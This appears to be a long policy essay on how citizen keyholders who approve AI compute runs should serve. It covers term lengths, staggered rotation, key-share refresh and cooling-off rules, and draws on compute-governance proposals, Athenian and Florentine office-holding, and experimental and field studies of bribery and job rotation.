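# Term length and rotation for citizens who hold keys to AI compute

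## What a citizen keyholder would control, and what the term rules must settle

A citizen keyholder is an ordinary member of the public whose approval counts towards permission to use a large AI computer. The keyholder approves by making a digital signature with a cryptographic key, a secret number that is usually stored on a small physical token. Nobody without the key can forge the signature. Several keyholders form a panel, and the computer runs, or runs a particular job, only if enough of them sign. A law creating such a panel would have to set how long each member serves, how successors take over and what work former members may do.

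The office of citizen keyholder is still hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI hardware and puts cryptographic control by several parties in the lowest class, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has worked out how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them fails to respond. Rules on terms of office would settle much of those last two questions, which concern people more than chips.

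One argument for spreading the keys comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their work, and a few people might gain exclusive access to it. A panel of citizen keyholders would restore some of that ability to refuse, provided its members stay independent of whoever wants to use the compute.

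### Why control can start with the machines

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Compute authority is the power to permit, refuse or stop the use of large computing clusters. Ansari lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning governments can keep chips from a buyer, because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced grades in 2023. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act already uses such a count to set extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

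Citizen keyholders would control only part of the world's AI compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that place roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China, so only a panel with authority in one of those countries could control much of it. Even that panel could miss smuggled chips. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US prosecutors dismantled it. The panel would also have no control over small models that run on consumer hardware.

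Ansari found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check in any of the three. Unless inspectors supply better evidence, a citizen keyholder would often have to base decisions on the applicant's own numbers.

### How an approval rule works

A panel could begin without new hardware. Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts, and a law could require them to get the panel's signatures before starting a large job. The panel would then depend on the company to obey. Designers of special chips want to remove that dependence by making the chips stop unless they receive a fresh authorisation. Ansari cites estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

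*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each controlling an operation the chip cannot do without. When the chip powers on, each block has a work allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever holds the authorising key, who signs it and returns the result as a licence. If the signature is genuine, the block raises its allowance. Each operation uses up a little of the allowance, and the block stops when none is left. Each licence matches only one random number, so nobody can reuse it.

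Petrie chose this arrangement, a dead man's switch, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. Keyholders never have to order a shutdown, because it happens automatically when too few of them sign.

The number of keyholders needed to permit or block a run depends on the threshold, which is the number who must agree before an approval is valid. On a panel of nine with a threshold of six, any six members can permit a run, even if the other three are ill, travelling or opposed. Any four can block it by withholding their signatures. In general, with *n* members and a threshold of *k*, *k* members can permit a run and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it.

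| Rule | Members needed to permit | Members needed to block | Absences the panel can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The table also shows how many members an outside interest would have to capture to control a decision. A member is captured when they serve that interest instead of the public, whether through bribery, favours, hopes of a job or just familiarity. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a company that wants an improper approval must capture six members, while a company that wants to shut down a rival needs only four. Raising the threshold makes it harder to get an improper approval but easier to shut down a rival.

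A 9 of 9 rule gives every member a veto, which a rule requiring many but not all approvals does not. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the effects of such vetoes in a system whose approvers are states. If every approver must sign each change to the rules, no group can change them to serve itself. But changes come slowly, and the approver least worried about risk decides how strict the rules can get. Worse, if the current rules expire on a set date, one approver can put pressure on all the others by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the current rules, while still requiring everyone to approve any change. They advise against making that number very low, because a few approvers could then secretly extend the old rules for their own data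 centres after the whole group had agreed on stricter ones.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto because they fear the others will combine against them. A panel of citizens has much less reason to want one. If each of nine members had a veto, a single bribe, illness or lost token could halt every cluster under the panel's authority. A threshold of something like 6 of 9 looks more sensible, but the rules must account for empty seats. If three members leave before their successors are ready, all six remaining members must agree, which gives each of them an unintended veto.

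### Who holds the keys in the existing designs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the simplest of the hardware designs in *d/acc* (January 2025). Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which should have no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for all devices, so the bodies could not keep one data centre running without keeping all of them running. Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, and offered the scheme in case legal liability proved too weak. Each week the signers would decide only whether to let all the hardware keep running, and any one of them could stop it by refusing to sign.

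Later in 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more flexible design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which inspects everything going in and out and can enforce rules. The second processor would block the chip if it did not receive an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The rules could cover particular jobs, so that a large new training run might need the approval of several states. The paper leaves open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

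Petrie's design for security blocks, published in September 2025, is harder to defeat because a thief would have to bypass thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging it. Petrie recommends that several independent parties guard the authorising key, so that nobody can steal it from one place. Petrie treats the choice of parties as outside the paper's scope, but in a footnote suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement.

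None of these designs includes citizens, so none sets a term of office for them. The closest is a footnote in which Aarne and Petrie imagine a state dividing its votes among several independent representatives. They doubt this would last, because states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc. Any keyholder who owed their seat to a government or a company would face the same pressure. This is one of the better arguments for sortition, the choice of office-holders by lottery, because members chosen that way don't owe their seats to anyone.

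Proposals that focus on citizens, by contrast, don't give them keys to AI compute. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* would have assemblies chosen by lot set the goals and red lines for AI worldwide, but would leave compute controls mostly to governments. The assembly would not approve individual classified operations. In the mathematical model in *Resourced Authority* (2026), participants' support for an AI agent, minus their opposition, determines how much compute it receives, up to a safety ceiling. This is closer to a continuous vote than to an office with a key. An older idea more closely resembles a citizen keyholder. According to *Our Journey*, a history of the Trustless Computing project, the "CivicRoom" of 2008 was to have five citizens, organised like a jury and accountable to a non-profit, vouch for the integrity of a room full of servers. The project's *Trustless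 Computing Paradigms* extend oversight by citizen witnesses and juries to other critical steps, from chip design to standard-setting, but neither proposal concerns AI compute.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) is the closest proposal that does give citizens a term. Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, wants a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three "constitutions", the documents that state what values an AI model should follow. Developers who wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices. Frazier calls this a brief sketch, and it does not cover reappointment, empty seats or later employment. The council would have no power over compute. A later council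 could correct a bad choice, whereas a keyholder's signature may release a training run that nobody can take back.

### Routine renewals and rare judgements

Keyholders would make two kinds of decision, and the right term may differ between them.

Most of the work would be routine renewal under a written rule. Members would sign when the inspectors had filed their report, the cluster had stayed within its limit, and no serious incident was open. A member serving one year would sign 52 times if renewals were weekly, or four times if they were quarterly. Members could not personally sign each licence for Petrie's security blocks, because a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion licences a day. The panel would have to approve a standing permission, and machines would issue the licences under it.

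The other kind of decision is how to judge an unusual request that the written rule doesn't cover. For example, a developer might ask for a training run far larger than any before it, or a model already in use might show signs of danger, so that the members must consider letting the authorisation lapse. Buterin's scheme exists for the second case, and until it arises the weekly signature is close to a formality.

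Short terms suit routine renewal fairly well, because a newcomer can learn a checklist quickly and a member who refuses to sign when every condition is met will stand out at once. Long terms add little and may get members into the habit of signing without reading.

The unusual request gives reasons for both longer and shorter terms. The member has to follow a technical argument from people who know far more, and memory of earlier cases would help, which favours longer terms. But this is also the vote that an applicant would pay most to influence, and there is no written rule for checking whether the member voted honestly. That favours terms too short for outsiders to build a relationship with the member.

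The problem is worse if unusual requests are rare. If they arrive at random, on average once every two years, about 78% of members with six-month terms would leave without having seen one, compared with 22% of members with three-year terms. Members on short terms could not learn judgement from the work itself and would need rehearsals or old cases to study.

Rule-writers could give the two tasks to different panels, or keep one panel and set a higher threshold for unusual requests, as Aarne and Petrie ask for more signatures to change rules than to extend them. Either way, applicants will try to pass off unusual requests as ordinary ones. Ansari describes several ways around a training limit, such as training a model below it and enlarging the model afterwards. It would be prudent to let a minority of the panel, perhaps three of nine, demand a full judgement on any request.

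### The choices to be made

A keyholder who serves longer should know the job better, but also gives outsiders more time to get close to them. Both are claims about how people behave in office, and either effect could be weaker than it sounds. Shorter terms also mean more handovers, and each handover is a chance to lose a key or give it to the wrong person. A panel of nine hands over three keys a year if members serve for three years, nine if they serve for one, and 54 if they serve for two months.

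The rules have to settle five things:

- How long a member serves. The term is the fixed period of service. Induction, the training and observation that a newcomer goes through before voting, has to be in proportion to it: three months is modest before a two-year term and heavy before a six-month one.
- Whether everyone leaves at once. Rotation is the regular replacement of members, or of the duties among them. Staggered terms end at different dates, so that only part of the panel is new at any time; the volunteers who hold keys for the internet's address system offer a working comparison. A hold-over rule lets a member stay past the end of the term until a successor is in place, which protects the threshold but gives someone a reason to delay the successor.
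- How the key changes hands. In Petrie's design the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the circuit, so a chip can never learn to recognise a new panel's key. Members have to change while the key stays the same. Cryptographers can arrange this by splitting the key into key shares, which are useless below the threshold, and replacing them all at a handover (a share refresh) so that old and new shares do not combine.
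- Whether a former member may return. A term limit caps the number of terms, or of years, that one person may serve. A member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.
- What work a member may take afterwards. A cooling-off rule bans people, for a set time before or after service, from working for those the office decides about. Here that means AI developers and cloud companies first of all, and they can offer a retiring keyholder far more than the panel is likely to pay.

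## Offices held for a day, two months or a year in Athens and Florence

In Athens in the fourth century BC, one citizen chosen by lot kept the keys to the city's treasures for a night and a day. In Florence in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, the nine leading magistrates served for two months. Both cities used lotteries and short terms to stop any one group from holding on to power. The Medici family still gained control of Florence, leaving the short terms in place but taking over the list of people whose names could be drawn.

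### One night and day with the keys

In *The Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle describes a Council of Five Hundred that prepared business for the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, and supervised most other officials. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied fifty councillors, chosen by lot for a year. Each tribe's fifty took a turn leading the Council, during which they were called the prytanes. A turn, or prytany, lasted 36 days for the first four tribes and 35 for the other six, adding up to a lunar year of 354 days.

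The prytanes had a president, also chosen by lot, who served for one night and one day and could never serve again. He kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the city's treasures and records. He and a third of the prytanes had to stay in the Tholus, the building where the prytanes ate. Each tribe's fifty councillors had to supply 35 or 36 presidents, so about 70% of councillors would have held the keys during their year.

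These rules made the president hard to bribe. Even on the last day of a prytany, about fifteen men were still eligible for the draw, and the man selected spent his whole term in company. But he chose his own companions, so a dishonest president could have picked his friends.

The president was mainly a custodian. The Assembly and the Council made the decisions, and he didn't chair their meetings. Before each meeting he drew lots for nine chairmen, one from each of the other tribes, who took over the agenda and declared the vote results. The tribe that wrote the agenda therefore had no control over the count. A citizen keyholder would both guard a key and judge when to use it, and the Athenian example supports a one-day term only for guarding it.

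### The checks around a one-year term

Athenian citizens could serve on the Council for at most two years in a lifetime and could hold each of the other civilian offices only once. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) cites an estimate that about a third of all citizens sat on the Council at some point. According to Aristotle, the city's chief magistrates, the archons, first ruled for life, then for ten years and finally for one. Even after the term was cut to one year, an archon called Damasias stayed for two years and two months, until his opponents removed him by force.

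With so many newcomers in office, the city relied on checks before, during and after each term. The outgoing Council examined the men chosen for the next one, and anyone it rejected could appeal to a court. Examiners asked each new archon who his parents were and whether he treated them well, paid his taxes and had done his military service. None of these questions tested skill. The examiners then invited accusations from anyone present, and they had to vote even if nobody accused the candidate, in case he had silenced his accusers.

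The Assembly voted once in every prytany, a period of about five weeks, on whether the magistrates were doing their work properly and should continue. Ten councillors, chosen by lot as auditors, also checked the magistrates' accounts in every prytany.

At the end of their terms, all officials gave their accounts to a separate board of auditors, who took the case to a court. An official convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes paid ten times the amount. After an official passed this audit, any citizen had three days to bring a further charge, and examiners sat in the marketplace at busy hours to receive it.

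Athens also regulated handovers. The treasurers of Athena received the goddess's statue, the temple ornaments and the money in front of the whole Council, so a missing item would be noticed while the outgoing treasurers could still be held responsible. A Council that failed to hand over its new warships finished to the next Council lost its customary reward.

Athens probably relied more on written records than on experienced staff to carry business from one year to the next. Aristotle's description gives little support to the idea that permanent clerks did the real work while amateur officials came and went. The clerk in charge of all public documents was chosen by lot, although voters had once elected distinguished men to the post. Aristotle gives no fixed term for the "public clerk" who looked after the tablets listing payments due, and this clerk may have stayed for years.

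Most of these checks would suit a compute panel's routine work. An auditor could confirm every few weeks that an inspector's report supported each signature, but could not check a rare judgement the way Athenian auditors counted money.

### Where Athens made exceptions

Athens filled some offices by election instead of lottery. Voters elected the ten generals and the other military officers, who could hold their posts any number of times. They also elected the treasurer of the military funds, the commissioners of a fund for public festivals, and the superintendent of the water supply. Generals still faced a confidence vote in every prytany. A general who lost it went on trial, and if the court acquitted him, he returned to his command.

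Some terms matched the schedule of the work. Ten commissioners, chosen by lot, served four-year terms running the games at the great festival of Athena, which was held every four years.

Aristotle doesn't explain these exceptions, but most of the elected posts called for skills that a random citizen was unlikely to have. Judging an unusual request for compute may also call for special skills, as a general's work did, which is a reason to give the panel experienced advisers or let some members serve longer. The Athenians guarded against the danger of long service by reviewing such officials often.

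Another change bears more directly on capture. The Council used to judge the plans for public buildings and the contract for the robe of Athena, but Athenians came to believe that it was showing favouritism and transferred the work to a jury chosen by lot. Aristotle reports the suspicion but gives no names or date. Still, people suspected that contractors had improperly influenced the councillors, even though they were unelected and served for just one year.

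Moving the decision on public works from the Council to a jury added few people. Owen and Smith put the smaller courts at 501 jurors, about the size of the Council. But each court sat for only one day, and lots decided which courtroom each juror sat in. A contractor had a year to befriend councillors, but if the juries for public works followed the same procedure, he would have had almost no time to find the jurors who would decide.

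The Council had also lost its power to punish. It sent a man named Lysimachus to the executioner, but another citizen rescued him, insisting that only a court could put a citizen to death. A court then acquitted Lysimachus, and the people passed a law giving courts the final decision on any penalty. In both cases Athens left the Council its routine duties and let people with no continuing position make the decisions most open to abuse.

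The lottery could be corrupted too. Local districts once ran the draw for some offices, and Aristotle says that they sold the places. Athens moved most of those draws up to the tribes. It also chose by lot the man who hung up the jurors' tickets during the daily draw, in case a permanent ticket-hanger learned to tamper with the results. Florence had much more trouble with corruption in its lotteries.

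### Two months in the Florentine government

Three bodies held the highest offices in Florence: the Signoria, which was the most important, and two advisory colleges, one with twelve members and the other with sixteen. The Signoria was made up of eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, its members served for two months, those of the smaller college for three and those of the larger for four. The city therefore had to fill 150 places a year, 54 of them in the Signoria.

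| Office | How chosen | Term | Return to the same office |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the prytanes, Athens | Lot | One night and day | Never |
| Councillor, Athens | Lot | One year | Once |
| Commissioner of the games, Athens | Lot | Four years | Never |
| General, Athens | Vote | One year | No limit |
| Member of the Signoria, Florence | Lot, from approved names | Two months | After 12 months |
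| Member of the advisory colleges, Florence | Lot, from approved names | Three or four months | After 12 months |

From 1328 Florence filled these offices in three steps. About every five years, neighbourhoods and guilds nominated citizens, and a commission voted on who was fit to serve. Officials then wrote the approved names on slips and put them into leather bags, which they locked in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. Shortly before each term ended, they carried the bags to the government palace and drew names in front of the magistrates until they had filled every seat. They passed over anyone who was dead, absent, too young, behind with his taxes or barred because of recent service.

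*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) reports that a man who finished a term could not return to the same office for 12 months or enter either of the other two bodies for four months. His relatives had to wait eight months. These rules kept a family from holding a seat continuously, but a man could still return many times. Men who served at least once between 1393 and 1479 averaged just over three terms, and the highest total was 18.

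Florence's draw for office seems to have been honest for a long time. Belloc and colleagues tested whether a man's surname predicted how often his name was drawn from the bags. Between 1393 and 1426, only four of the surnames that did so belonged to families known to support or oppose the Medici, and those four showed no bias towards either side.

The first step was the weak one, because the commission that approved the names consisted of the men then in office and eighty prominent citizens they had picked. A magistrate served for only two months, but he could influence who would be eligible for office over the next five years.

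### How the Medici kept the rules and took control

In the 1420s, wars against Milan and Lucca emptied Florence's treasury, and the city turned to voluntary loans from its richest citizens. The banker Cosimo de' Medici lent at least three times as much as anyone else, and his rivals feared his influence. In 1433, the drawing of lots for office put several of their allies in the government, which exiled him.

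The next year's draw favored Cosimo. The rival party had held a new scrutiny after banishing him, but Kent (1975), in *The Florentine Reggimento in the Fifteenth Century*, notes that it combined the new bags with old ones, some from as early as 1391. The old bags still held the names of people it could not trust. The Signoria that took office on 1 September 1434 called a public assembly, which created a balìa, a commission with emergency powers. By the end of the month, it had recalled Cosimo and begun exiling his enemies. The city then held another scrutiny and made new bags.

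Cosimo's party took steps to control the next draw. Florence already had officials called *accoppiatori*, who had sometimes preselected candidates since the 1340s. From about 1387, some of the priors were also drawn from a special small bag of names thought loyal to the ruling group. Cosimo's opponents understood the method too. In verses attributed to him and translated by Kent, Niccolò da Uzzano, a leading figure in the older ruling group, advises his allies to get their own candidates nominated if they want "a well-filled purse". The Medici used the *accoppiatori* far more thoroughly, according to Brown University, and controlled Florence while seldom holding office.

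The surname test shows the effect. From 1427, every family drawn from the bags unusually often was in the Medici network. From 1457, the families of known allegiance that were drawn unusually rarely were all opponents of the Medici. Yet Belloc and colleagues found that seats were, if anything, spread slightly more evenly than before. Between 1427 and 1456, 145 families that had held no seat in the earlier period took about a fifth of the places, so anyone judging the system by its turnover would have thought it was working well.

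Office also seems to have become more profitable. Before the Medici took over, each extra term went with a rise of about one percentile in the city's wealth ranking, but this link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues used the random draws to isolate the effect of office itself. For terms held between 1457 and 1479, each extra term went with a rise of about four and a half percentiles. The draws were no longer random by then, so this doesn't prove that office made these men rich. But the city had also begun paying Medici supporters higher interest on their loans than it paid other lenders.

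The bags also gave the Medici an easy favour to hand out. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) reproduces a slip from 1431 for Zanobi Strozzi, who was 19 and too young to serve. Officials first drew his name for one of the highest offices in 1472, and even then he did not take a seat. Fathers had begun entering under-age sons before the Medici came to power, and the number of such names grew under Medici rule. Belloc and colleagues read these entries as a signal that a young man might one day join the elite. A family could be grateful for a place in the bag, or afraid to lose it, even if none of its members ever served.

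The war debts and Cosimo's money mattered more in all this than the two-month term, which had coexisted with a fairly honest draw for decades. But the short terms may have made the magistrates easier to ignore. Witt (1976), in *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, quotes Giovanni Cavalcanti, who sat in the government's councils in the 1420s, before Cosimo took control, and heard that "many were elected to office but few to the government". Cavalcanti's friends told him that the real decisions were made at dinners and in private studies.

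Medici control was not secure either. It depended on the balìa as well as the electoral lists, according to *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023), and the city's older councils could refuse to renew the special arrangements. They refused between 1454 and 1458, according to the Reviews in History review of John Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*. Opponents of the rigged elections tried again in 1465–66 but failed.

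After the Medici fell in 1494, a Great Council of more than 3,000 members took over the choice of Florence's magistrates, using electors who could not hold the offices themselves. In 1502, hoping for a more stable government, the city replaced the short term of the Standard-bearer of Justice with a life term and gave the office to Piero Soderini. The Medici returned in 1512.

### What carries over to a compute panel

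Athens examined people one at a time after the draw and let them appeal to a court. In Florence, the men already in power controlled who was approved before the draw. A compute panel would need some vetting, for instance to check whether a new member owns shares in an AI company. It would be safer to draw names from a complete public register and vet people afterwards on published grounds, with a right of appeal. If officials first compile a list of suitable citizens, an AI developer would gain more by influencing that list than by bribing members one by one.

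Statistical analysis would not reveal a rigged draw in time. Belloc and colleagues had records of 34,546 draws, but a nine-member panel with three-year terms would fill only about three seats a year, so decades could pass before a pattern became visible. The procedure itself therefore has to be hard to rig, with a public draw and frequent changes in who runs it, as with the Athenian ticket-hanger.

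Cosimo's loans raise a different worry, that a government which depends on one AI company for revenue or defence may find it hard to resist that company's views about the panel, whatever terms of office the law sets.

For unusual requests, the law could borrow from the Athenian jury. Instead of asking nine known members to decide, it could keep a larger pool of trained citizens and draw a panel only when a request arrives, which would leave the applicant little time to approach the panel. Owen and Smith stress that Athenian jurors only heard both sides and voted, without discussing the case. They could do that in a day, but a technical dispute about a new AI model would probably take weeks, and the applicant could use that time to find the jurors.

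A small compute panel can copy Athenian term lengths much more easily than the large membership that protected the Athenian Council from corruption. Aristotle thought small bodies were easier to corrupt than large ones, whether by money or influence. Someone who wanted to buy a majority of the Council needed 251 men, while someone who wanted to buy a 6-of-9 panel would need only six.

The one-day term also depended on the keys being simple metal objects. Once the president handed them over, he no longer had them, and a thief would still have had to carry the treasure out of a building. A former keyholder who had secretly copied a digital key could keep signing from anywhere, and the new holder might not notice. If a compute panel changed its custodian every day, as Athens did, it would have 354 possible copies to guard against by the end of a lunar year, unless its tokens prevented copying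 or it refreshed the key shares at every handover.

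## Whether outside influence grows with time in office

Short terms protect against capture only if outsiders gain influence over officials over time. Economists have tested this on Italian mayors, students playing a bribery game and bank staff. Officials who deal with the same people for years seem to treat them more favourably. But officials who are about to leave for good have less to lose, and in several studies they behaved worse.

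### Why a bribe needs time

Neither a company nor the official it bribes can sue if the other breaks the deal, so each needs some other reason to trust the other. The usual reason is that they expect to deal again, so the official delivers this month's favour to get next month's payment.

Suppose a developer pays a keyholder $10,000 at the start of every month to sign a renewal even though the inspector's report is missing, and the keyholder would want at least $8,000 to risk getting caught. The arrangement is worth $2,000 a month to the keyholder. Taking the money and refusing to sign would leave the keyholder $8,000 better off that month, but the developer would stop paying.

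A keyholder with two years left signs, because 23 more months of the arrangement are worth $46,000. With three months left, the two remaining months are worth only $4,000, so the keyholder does better by keeping the money and refusing to sign. The developer can predict this, so it doesn't pay the keyholder.

In general, if the payment is *b*, the risk costs *c* and *n* months remain, counting the present one, the bargain holds only if (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*. The developer can therefore rescue a failing bargain by paying more:

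| Months left | Monthly payment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 24 | $8,348 |
| 12 | $8,727 |
| 6 | $9,600 |
| 3 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $16,000 |
| 1 | No advance payment is enough |

Cutting the time left from two years to three months raises the monthly price by less than half, which a large AI developer would hardly notice. A short term stops this kind of bribe completely only in the last month. In experiments, people don't reason far enough ahead to reject such a bargain from the start, although in strict logic they should, because a deal that is sure to collapse in the last month gives nobody a reason to honour it in the month before, and so on back to the first day.

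*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, by Coviello and Gagliarducci, suggests a different reason why time might matter, which is that a corrupt official must first find a willing partner. In its model, some mayors and some contractors are open to bribery, but nobody knows which ones, and they meet at random. If one contractor in five were willing, a corrupt mayor would have a 20% chance of finding one at the first meeting, 36% after two meetings and 67% after five. A keyholder would deal with only a few large developers, perhaps every week, so this search could end within months.

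The two explanations imply different times when a member is most at risk. A promise of future payments is worth most on the first day, when the whole term remains, but the member has not yet met anyone who might make such a promise. Studies that measure only "time in office" can confuse the two effects.

### Evidence that familiarity leads to favours

Coviello and Gagliarducci examined 28,058 auctions that Italian towns held for public works between 2000 and 2005. Firms competed by offering a discount on a maximum price, so fewer bidders and smaller discounts suggest a worse deal for the town. Corruption might itself help a mayor win re-election, which would bias a simple comparison of new and long-serving mayors. They therefore compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the towns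 should otherwise be alike.

A mayor's extra term reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by about 6%, which added roughly €3,400 to the cost of an average €540,000 project. The share of contracts going to the firm that won most often under the mayor rose by about a quarter. This last result is less reliable because Coviello and Gagliarducci also found an effect on repeat winners when they repeated the test at made-up winning margins, where there should have been none.

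A change in the law allowed a second test. In March 1993 Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had already begun, so mayors first elected just before the change could serve one more term than those first elected just after it. In this test, an extra term meant about 17% fewer bidders and 10% smaller discounts.

Projects ran about a month later for each extra term the mayor had served, which makes it less likely that experienced mayors were simply choosing builders who cost more but do better work. Long-serving mayors also relied more heavily on a single official to run their auctions, which may be how they influenced the results. Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that any mayor took a bribe.

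These results are weaker evidence about short terms than about very long ones. An Italian mayor's term lasted four or five years, so even a keyholder with a three-year term would leave before the point where the main comparison begins. In the simpler comparison of all mayors, each additional year in office was associated with about 2% fewer bidders, so the difference between a one-year and a three-year term would be quite small. A keyholder chosen by lot also doesn't need votes, which local contractors can help a mayor win.

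Laboratory experiments show the effect of repeated dealing more directly. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) had students at the University of Bonn play firms and officials in a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the pair ran a 0.3% risk of losing everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest option, worth 36 talers to each of them, and a corrupt one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to the official. The corrupt choice also cost each of the 16 other players three talers.

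An official who had accepted six talers would finish the round with 54 by choosing honestly and 48 by favouring the firm. The firm would finish with 28 in the first case and 48 in the second, compared with 36 if it had offered nothing. Within a single round the official always gains by taking the bribe and choosing honestly, so a firm that expects this should never offer one.

When the same two people played together for all 30 rounds, officials made the corrupt choice 43.3% of the time, even though everyone knew when the game would end. When Abbink assigned new partners at random every round, the figure fell to 14.3%. The average bribe firms offered fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials who received a bribe were less likely to make the corrupt choice in return.

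Requiring six of nine members to approve a decision would magnify the difference between fixed and changing partners. If each member gave in to outside influence independently at the rate Abbink found in fixed pairs, at least six would give in about 14% of the time. At the rate for changing partners, at least six would give in about once in 2,000 decisions. Real members would not be independent, because one developer could approach all of them with the same offer, and the stakes would be far higher than a student's fee for taking part in an experiment. But the threshold and the rotation rule clearly strengthen each other.

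Later experiments mostly agree. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning a favour. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer of them and make fewer corrupt decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced a stranger. German firms bribed strangers less often and offered them less, which suggests they expected this.

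Abbink tested rotation by giving participants a new partner for every decision. A panel whose members all serve for two months and see the same developer every week would be closer to the experiment's fixed pairs, at least until the two months were up. The experiment therefore supports changing who decides each request more than it supports shortening everyone's term.

### How officials behave when they know they are leaving

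Familiarity can also distort judgement without any payment from an outsider. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to new clients after about three years. Each month, officers rated their clients' risk of default, with 1 being the lowest. Over an officer's first two years with a client, the ratings became more favourable and less accurate. By the end of the second year, clients rated 2 were no more likely to default than clients rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings.

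In the third year, officers rated their clients honestly again. The gap in default rates between clients rated 1 and 2 reached 28 percentage points, and the optimistic bias disappeared. Officers expected a successor who could report a bad loan without being blamed for it. An officer who admitted a problem in the third year lost about 15% of their clients, but the damage to their career was two to four times as great if the successor exposed it instead. Even officers who ended up keeping their clients became more honest in the third year, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change how they rated clients.

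A keyholder who approved a cluster in their first year might similarly not want to admit in their second that the approval was a mistake. A successor with access to the files would make the mistake harder to hide. But nearly all the Argentine officers still worked for the bank years later, so they could face consequences for their mistakes, whereas a keyholder leaves when their term ends. For the threat of exposure to deter keyholders, audits would need the power to reopen former members' decisions and punish serious misconduct, as the Athenian audits had.

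*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation made lending worse at a state-owned bank in India that moved its officers every three years. One-year crop loans that officers made in their last six months were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. This rose to 18% for loans made in the last three months and 22% for those made in the last month. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so officers had to rely on their own impressions. When a loan went bad after the handover, the bank couldn't tell whether the old officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the new one had failed to monitor the loan.

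As the same Indian officers approached the end of a posting, they became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, because a successor could easily look up the default in the written record. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that rotation helps when the next person can check the work and does harm otherwise.

This suggests that departing members of a compute panel would handle routine renewals well, since each depends on documents that a successor can read. An unusual request is more like a crop loan, because it calls for judgement and the consequences may appear after the member has left. The law could require members to record their reasons before they sign, and bar them from deciding unusual requests in their last few months.

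*Instability and the Incentives for Corruption* (Campante, Chor and Do, 2008) describes two opposing effects of time in office. Leaders who may soon lose power have more reason to embezzle while they can. But companies have more reason to bribe secure leaders, who can provide long-lasting favours such as mining concessions. The paper compares countries and finds that perceived corruption was lowest where chief executives lasted about seven to nine years on average, and higher where they lasted a much shorter or longer time.

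That figure is a poor basis for choosing a keyholder's term because it comes from national leaders and from surveys of how corrupt countries seem, and a keyholder has no treasury to steal from. Short terms might also protect a compute panel less than they protect other offices. In the model of Campante and colleagues, a company won't pay much to an insecure official because the licence it gets in return becomes worthless when the official loses office. But a finished training run keeps its value after every panel member who approved it has left.

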